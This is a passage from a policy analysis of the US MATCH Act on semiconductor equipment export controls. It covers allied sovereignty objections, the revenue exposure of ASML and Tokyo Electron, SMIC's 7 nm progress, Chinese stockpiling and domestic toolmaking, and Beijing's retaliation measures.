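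Starting on the day the act became law, US officials would ask each allied supplier country to adopt countrywide controls on the key machines, a presumption of denial on exports of all covered items to the key plants, and a licence requirement for servicing at those plants. An ally could use other rules if they had "the same practical effect". After 120 days, the officials would report to Congress on their progress and on any incentives that allies still needed.

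By day 240 they would have to certify that all allied supplier countries had complied, or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking concrete, verifiable steps.

Without the certification, the Commerce Department would have to restrict key machines from the countries that had not matched US controls, either by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by limiting the use of essential American components. It would also have to prohibit those countries' exports of any covered item to the key plants. The text suggests removing existing exemptions for allied countries, which would undo the December 2024 bargain. BIS would then write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers to explain their legal duties and the penalties.

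The definition of a covered item is so broad that a toolmaker could hardly design a product to avoid it. It includes any foreign product with more than 0% controlled American content, as well as products containing chips presumed to be made with American technology or equipment, even if the chips are foreign.

The act treats servicing similarly. Its definition covers both in-person and remote work, including installation, repair, training, software updates and maintenance advice. The April bills required a policy of denial for servicing licences. The later texts require only a licence, but officials must certify each year that servicing applications face the same standard as exports, which is a presumption of denial.

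The House bill's servicing clause could affect even an ally that complies. The bill's certification has to cover every supplier country, so it would fail if the Netherlands matched US controls and Japan did not. The new export restrictions would then apply to Japan, but the servicing clause covers every covered item in a key plant, with no exception for Dutch machines. The Commerce Department could lift the requirement for the Netherlands but would not have to. The Senate bill avoids this problem by certifying each country separately.

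Existing plants in China that remain under foreign ownership are exempt. This protects the memory factories of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, but not any new plant they might build. The House texts expire after five years.

### The sponsors' case

In the findings of the April bills, the sponsors argue that China exploits gaps between American and allied controls and uses the resulting chips for military purposes. They also want American toolmakers to compete on equal terms with allied ones. The bills bar any extension of the deadline that would harm US companies' technology leadership relative to allied companies. FDD Action, which supports the bill, likewise says the bill is meant to close the gap between American and allied controls.

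The sponsors have also addressed some objections through the drafting. The Senate bill calls a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, the "best and most sustainable path to alignment". The June text adds consultation with allies during the review. It also lets officials keep their certifications and several of their reports confidential, which could help a government that fears Chinese retaliation. An ally that adopts matching controls can have the US ones lifted.

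These are real concessions on timing and method. They do not change who decides whether an ally has done enough.

### The sovereignty objection

The Dutch government has objected for months. In June 2026 the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left talks in Washington mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the government formally rejected the MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and economic risk, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported. Parliament backed ASML, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026).

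The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own export control decisions. Five days later the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on one another. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, then called the bill "extremely unwise". People's Daily Online reported these statements in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an interest in the dispute, but the remarks fit what the Dutch government had already said elsewhere.

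Dutch MPs made a different argument in a letter to US lawmakers in early December. They warned that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten also announced a direct appeal to Congress, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported.

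The Netherlands accepted a milder form of this bargain in September 2024, when it listed two older scanners to regain the right to license them. The MATCH Act would extend that arrangement to far more machines and to servicing, and would keep the allies under review. If US officials decided that an ally had materially weakened its controls, even through the way it handled licence applications, they would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days. A Dutch minister who approved too many exports could therefore lose authority over them even if Dutch law stayed the same. I think this is the strongest part of the sovereignty objection.

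Dutch law creates another difficulty because it gives the government only narrow powers over unlisted goods. The Netherlands could therefore match the act's controls on machines more easily than the act's ban on nearly everything bound for a key plant. The phrase "the same practical effect" gives negotiators some room, though Washington would decide how much.

### What the toolmakers could lose

China accounted for 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS. The share was about 20% in 2026, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on the trade paper Digitimes. According to the same report, ASML has called the bill a bad idea that would speed up China's own toolmaking.

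Estimates of the damage to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. China accounted for 27% of ASML's 2025 revenue of about €33 billion, or roughly €9 billion, so IO+'s figure is close to ASML's entire Chinese business and is best read as a ceiling. JPMorgan expects the proposed controls to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). That is half of China's present share of revenue, which seems plausible if ASML can still supply foreign-owned plants and sell its less advanced machines.

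Both estimates cover the whole act. A servicing ban alone would probably cost ASML less at first, because it could keep selling to plants outside the ban. Over time the ban might cost it more than the lost service fees, since Chinese buyers have little reason to choose a machine whose maker may have to stop servicing it. 葉 notes that Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure.

### Memory chips and the negotiators

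CSIS raised two practical objections in *New Momentum, Old Problems*, its analysis of the first version of the bill. One was that suddenly ending deliveries or servicing could raise memory chip prices worldwide, because CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML machines and would produce less. Memory chips were already scarce because of demand from AI data centres, and prices had risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

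CSIS did not estimate the size of that effect. The exemption for foreign-owned plants removes part of the risk, because Samsung and SK Hynix could keep producing in China. It does not cover CXMT and YMTC, whose progress the sponsors want to stop. The objection also depends on a servicing ban working quickly and hurting Chinese chipmakers for at least some years.

The other objection is about staff. According to CSIS, BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements, restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back working-level contact with foreign governments. Under the act, this weakened agency would have to review a whole industry and negotiate with several governments at the same time. If the talks ran late, US controls would follow automatically, even if Washington had caused the delay. The later House texts ease this problem by allowing 90 more days, but they do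 not provide more negotiators.

The White House may not want the mandate either. CSIS thought it could complicate the administration's efforts to keep trade relations with China calm. According to 葉, a senior European official said that when the EU complained, the White House replied only that the bill was Congress's initiative. Ricketts still maintains that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry.

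### The defence bill in December 2026

The sponsors' best chance is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Baumgartner's June amendment is weak evidence that the final bill will include the sponsors' act, because members filed more than 1,300 amendments, judging by the numbering in a House Rules Committee list.

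On 5 December 葉 reported that Congress was still trying to add the act to the defence bill and hoped to hold the final vote before the year-end recess. 葉 gave the deadline as 150 days and linked to the Senate bill, but the negotiators had not settled the text. If the president signed the act on 31 December, the Netherlands and Japan would have until 30 May 2027 to comply under the Senate version, and until 28 August, or 27 October with the extension, under the later House versions.

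## What the controls did to China, the toolmakers and trade

Both sides of the MATCH Act debate rely on forecasts that events since 2022 have partly tested. Supporters predicted that matching the US controls would hold back China's advanced chips. Opponents predicted heavy losses for ASML and Tokyo Electron, faster progress by Chinese toolmakers, and retaliation from Beijing. The evidence on all four predictions is weakened by the fact that nobody can observe what China would have built, bought or done without the controls.

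### SMIC's 7 nm chips

SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips before the United States restricted chipmaking machines in October 2022. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported the first of them that summer, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). SMIC then used an improved process, N+2, to make the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone processor, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. Huawei began selling the phone at the end of August 2023, days before the first Dutch list took effect. A wafer takes months to pass through a factory, so SMIC must already have had the machines. The chip is therefore weak evidence of whether the allied controls work.

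The Kirin 9030, from late 2025, is a better test. TechInsights' teardown, *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), identified the process as N+3, a further refinement of SMIC's 7 nm technology. Ahmad and Wagner then cut through the chip and compared it with one TSMC had made on N6, an older process that uses some EUV. SMIC's chip has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, and TSMC's has 107.7 million.

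SMIC needed extra manufacturing steps to reach that density. Its finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, too close even for ordinary double patterning, so Ahmad and Wagner infer that it used quadruple patterning. For the fins of the transistors, the factory probably prints lines 128 nm apart, coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the original line, which leaves two lines of film in its place. Repeating the process gives lines 32 nm apart. Much of the precision comes from deposition and etching machines, so controls on those machines matter as well as controls on scanners. The scanner's accuracy still matters when the factory cuts the lines into separate pieces.

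The finished chip is also inefficient. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap is due to Huawei's core design, so the comparison overstates SMIC's disadvantage. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could still reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV, but each step would cost more and leave less room for error.

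A teardown shows the pattern on a chip but not which scanner printed it. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a congressional investigation that used data from the five largest toolmakers, describes both the NXT:1980i and the newer NXT:2000i series as capable of 7 nm production. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* attributes N+3 to equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. This claim is thinly sourced, and ASML could still sell the better scanners to China in 2023. The scanners used for N+3 were probably bought before 2024, but the exact year is unknown.

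### How many advanced chips China makes

Estimates of SMIC's output differ by more than a factor of two. China makes fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably per month, and wants to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called those figures conservative. Capacity is higher than output, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

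Estimates of how many Ascend AI processors Huawei makes also vary widely. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a US government assessment of at most 200,000 in 2025, a press figure of 250,000, and one analysis that reached 800,000 by counting stockpiled parts. Even the highest is far below the 14 million AI chips the committee expected American companies to produce and deploy in the United States that year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

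Controls on machines don't explain all of that gap. Epoch AI finds that the immediate limit on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor, and SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC has more than enough capacity to make the processors. The United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024, under a separate control. Machine controls may still contribute, because CXMT needs foreign equipment to make the memory in China.

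Advanced production is also spreading. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts that Hua Hong will produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Controls on particular factories become less effective as more factories adopt the process. SMIC's record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is weaker evidence of progress. The company attributed the revenue to power chips, controllers and specialty memory, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Those products rarely need a 7 nm process.

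The case that controls slowed China is therefore strongest for EUV. Without it, SMIC has to use quadruple patterning, and it has only now reached the density of a TSMC process several generations old. But the Dutch had blocked EUV since 2019, before the 2023 lists. The effect of those lists is harder to detect, partly because of the equipment Chinese factories bought before and after them.

### What China bought, and when

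Chinese customs recorded $47.1 billion of chipmaking equipment imports in 2024, including $14.3 billion from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain*, a Nikkei Asia analysis of customs data, gives 2025 figures and growth rates for three other countries. The 2024 figures below for those countries are calculated from these.

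| Shipped from | 2024 | 2025 | Total, 2020–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | $14.3 billion | $6.4 billion (first half) | Over $42 billion |
| Netherlands | – | – | $35 billion |
| Singapore | About $4.9 billion | $5.7 billion | – |
| Malaysia | Under $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | – |
| United States | About $3 billion | About $2 billion | – |

The Japanese total looks low compared with the figure for 2024 alone, so the two analyses probably count different goods. Customs data also record where a shipment started, not who made the machine. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, mostly on machines shipped from outside the United States. The fall in direct American shipments is therefore a poor measure of China's access to American tools.

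ASML's sales show stockpiling more clearly. The House Select Committee on the CCP calculated the share of ASML's scanners, by number of machines, that went to China.

| ASML scanners | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry (printing through air) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All types | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of dry scanners rose by 28 percentage points even though the Netherlands has not restricted them, so no deadline explains the rise. More likely causes are new Chinese factories for older kinds of chip and weak demand elsewhere, although some buyers may have feared future controls. China's share of immersion scanners rose by 44 points. The extra 16 points are consistent with stockpiling, but they are only a rough measure of it.

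Chinese buyers also switched to the best machine they could still get. Between 2023 and 2024, their orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled, while orders for the restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. Most Chinese factories could still buy the NXT:1980i even after the Netherlands began requiring a licence for it in September 2024. Buying continued after that date, and IO+ puts purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion.

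If the NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips, the 2023 Dutch list, which restricted only more advanced models, raised SMIC's costs without preventing 7 nm production. The committee concluded that the allies should restrict exports of all immersion scanners to anywhere in China. That follows if the aim is to stop 7 nm production, but China has already bought hundreds of the machines.

### The alleged EUV machine

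In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China, as Bloomberg first reported. ASML said it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). It added that nobody could move or run one without its knowledge, because the machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing.

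Unnamed American officials said they had indications that ASML was acting in bad faith, but produced no evidence. The Dutch foreign ministry said it enforces the restrictions "very strictly", according to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026).

ASML's denial is more convincing than the allegation. The Kirin 9030 was made with quadruple patterning, which a factory with a working EUV scanner would have less reason to use. This supports the denial a little, but one chip cannot rule out a machine in a laboratory. The Decoder reported that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 with second-hand parts. That might explain some of the suspicion, but nobody has shown a connection.

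### What the toolmakers said and what they sold

ASML's leaders have sometimes predicted that losing China would hurt the company only briefly. Peter Wennink, then chief executive, said that if China were shut out, customers would build the factories elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". He did not expect the outlook for 2030 to change much, the House Select Committee on the CCP reports. ASML has also said that demand elsewhere would offset lost Chinese sales.

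His successor, Christophe Fouquet, forecast in 2024 that China would make up a bit over 25% of machine sales in 2025. The actual figure was 33%. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, wrote in the *Financial performance* part of its 2025 annual report that Chinese demand for DUV machines had been stronger than expected.

Sources disagree on China's share of ASML's 2025 sales because some count only machines and others include servicing and upgrades. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) gives 33% as China's share of total sales, but TrendForce traces that figure to an ASML presentation that covers only machines. KrASIA puts China's share of all sales at 29.1%, and CSIS puts it at 27%.

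Of the two figures for China's share of ASML's total sales in 2025, 29.1% is very probably right and 27% too low. The annual report gives machine sales of €24.5 billion and total sales of €32.7 billion. China's 33% share of machine sales was therefore about €8.1 billion. If its share of total sales was 29.1%, Chinese customers also paid about €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades, but if it was 27%, they paid only about €0.7 billion. They paid about €1.25 billion in 2024, based on the 41% share of machine sales in Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* and the committee's 36% share of all sales. A fall by almost half in 2025 is hard to believe, because ASML's service business grew by 26% worldwide that year and the number of its machines in China was rising.

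| ASML and China | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of machine sales | 41% | 33% | – |
| Share of all sales | 36% | 29% | About 20% |
| Approximate sales | €10.2 billion | €9.5 billion | €6.8–7.8 billion |

The 2026 figure for sales to China is estimated as ASML's expected 20% share of the €34–39 billion in total sales it forecast at the start of the year. On this estimate, sales to China would fall by roughly €2 billion while ASML's total sales grew. ASML has linked the 20% to China's share of its order backlog, not to a new rule. In October 2026 Fouquet still described Chinese demand as strong, with new factories supporting it in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

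Tokyo Electron depends on China more, earning over 40% of its revenue there in fiscal 2025. Its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, expected about 35% the following year and was unsure whether the share would drop below 30% after that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

So the controls of 2023–2025 did not cost either firm much. The five largest toolmakers together sold $38 billion to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. But full matching could have cost far more than these figures suggest, because the allies left so much unrestricted. The committee's data allow a rough estimate. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion, and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, to Chinese companies that were already on US restricted lists. That was 9% of their combined revenue. The share rises to 19% if it includes companies that the United States had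 listed by February 2025. Matching US controls on named companies would probably have cost somewhat less than those figures, since even the three American toolmakers sold $786 million to companies already on the lists.

Market conditions have so far favoured Wennink's argument that factories would move elsewhere. Equipment spending rose by 90% in Taiwan and 26% in South Korea in 2025, according to the industry association SEMI, but much of that growth came from demand for AI chips rather than from factories leaving China. A ban that took effect during a slump would hurt toolmakers more.

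### China's own toolmakers

Dassen said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. The best evidence for this is a change in what Chinese chipmakers buy. SMIC and other large chipmakers used to prefer American equipment and gave local suppliers few chances. After the United States tightened its restrictions in 2023, they turned to Naura and AMEC, two Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools, according to StratNews Global's *China Enforces 50% Local Equipment Rule for Chipmakers*. Naura is now testing etching machines on SMIC's 7 nm line. Toolmakers learn a great deal from running their machines in a working factory, and government money cannot easily replace that experience.

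Beijing has since made the preference compulsory. Chipmakers that want approval for new capacity must show that at least half of the equipment is Chinese, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The government has not published the rule. Officials call 50% a minimum but grant exemptions for advanced production lines, especially for lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools*.

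Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chipmaking industry anyway. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* dates China's large programme to build up chipmakers and their suppliers to 2014 and 2015, although it explains that allied controls later gave the programme a new reason. An official roadmap of 2015 called for Chinese immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will inevitably use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market.

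The timing partly supports Moolenaar's side. Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the home market from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and most of that period came before the Dutch and Japanese lists. Growth continued afterwards, with Naura's revenue rising from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Earlier US sanctions, subsidies and the factory boom could all have contributed, so nobody can say how much the allied controls added to this growth.

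In lithography, by contrast, CSIS estimates that Chinese production meets only about 1% of the country's needs. Chinese state-linked buyers placed 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about $121 million, or little more than 1% of ASML's revenue from machines sold in China that year. China missed its 2025 target for a commercially viable immersion scanner, though SMIC is reportedly testing a prototype. Between 2019 and 2024 China gained market share in six kinds of equipment, including etching and deposition, while the Netherlands gained 11 percentage points in lithography, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

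ASML's warning is therefore more convincing for Tokyo Electron's products than for ASML's. Chinese firms already make usable etching and deposition machines, so a ban would immediately give them customers. No Chinese firm can yet sell an equivalent of ASML's immersion scanners, and although a ban would create demand for one, Chinese firms would still lack the optics to build it. But a ban would also remove one obstacle to developing Chinese scanners, because chipmakers have little reason to struggle with a poor local machine while they can buy a good Dutch one.

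### Retaliation from Beijing

China lobbied both governments. In April 2023 its foreign minister, Qin Gang, urged his Japanese counterpart, Yoshimasa Hayashi, not to help Washington hold back China's chip industry. In March 2024 Xi Jinping told the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, that no force could stop China's technological progress. Japan went ahead with its list, and the Netherlands later extended its own twice. Chinese pressure may have influenced what the two governments left unrestricted, but only records of their private deliberations could prove it.

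On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its list, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Of China's measures, this one looks most like retaliation. China cited national security and named no country, much as the Dutch and Japanese governments had done, and the United States was also an obvious target. The day after the United States tightened its controls again in December 2024, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, but not to the Netherlands or Japan.

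Japan had reason to fear worse, given the reported warnings of 2024 about critical minerals. China has since taken several measures against Japanese firms, but probably because of a dispute over Taiwan rather than Japan's controls on machines. Relations worsened in November 2025, when the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In September 2026 China began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical for depositing thin films on chips. Its stated reason was dumping, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports of key* (2026).

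The Nexperia dispute should also be considered separately from the equipment controls. In 2025 the Dutch government took back control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of older chips. CSIS attributes this partly to American pressure over a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut Honda facilities in Mexico. The episode shows how much damage China can do in a dispute with the Netherlands, but not that limits on ASML would provoke the same response.

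In April 2026 China gave itself new legal means to retaliate. One set of regulations brought its export controls and anti-sanctions rules into a single framework for supply chain security. Another, issued on 7 April, allows countermeasures against foreign laws that Beijing considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to People's Daily Online. The first MATCH bill had appeared five days earlier, so officials had probably drafted the regulations before they saw it. IO+ reports that foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions face heavy penalties under Chinese decrees adopted in 2026.

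Under these rules, which government imposes a control may matter as much as what it restricts. If the Netherlands restricts a scanner under Dutch law, ASML can say it is following its own government's decision about exports from Dutch territory. If ASML stops a delivery because the United States claims jurisdiction over a machine built in Veldhoven, it is doing what the 7 April regulations are meant to punish. China could retaliate in either case, but it would have clearer legal grounds in the second.
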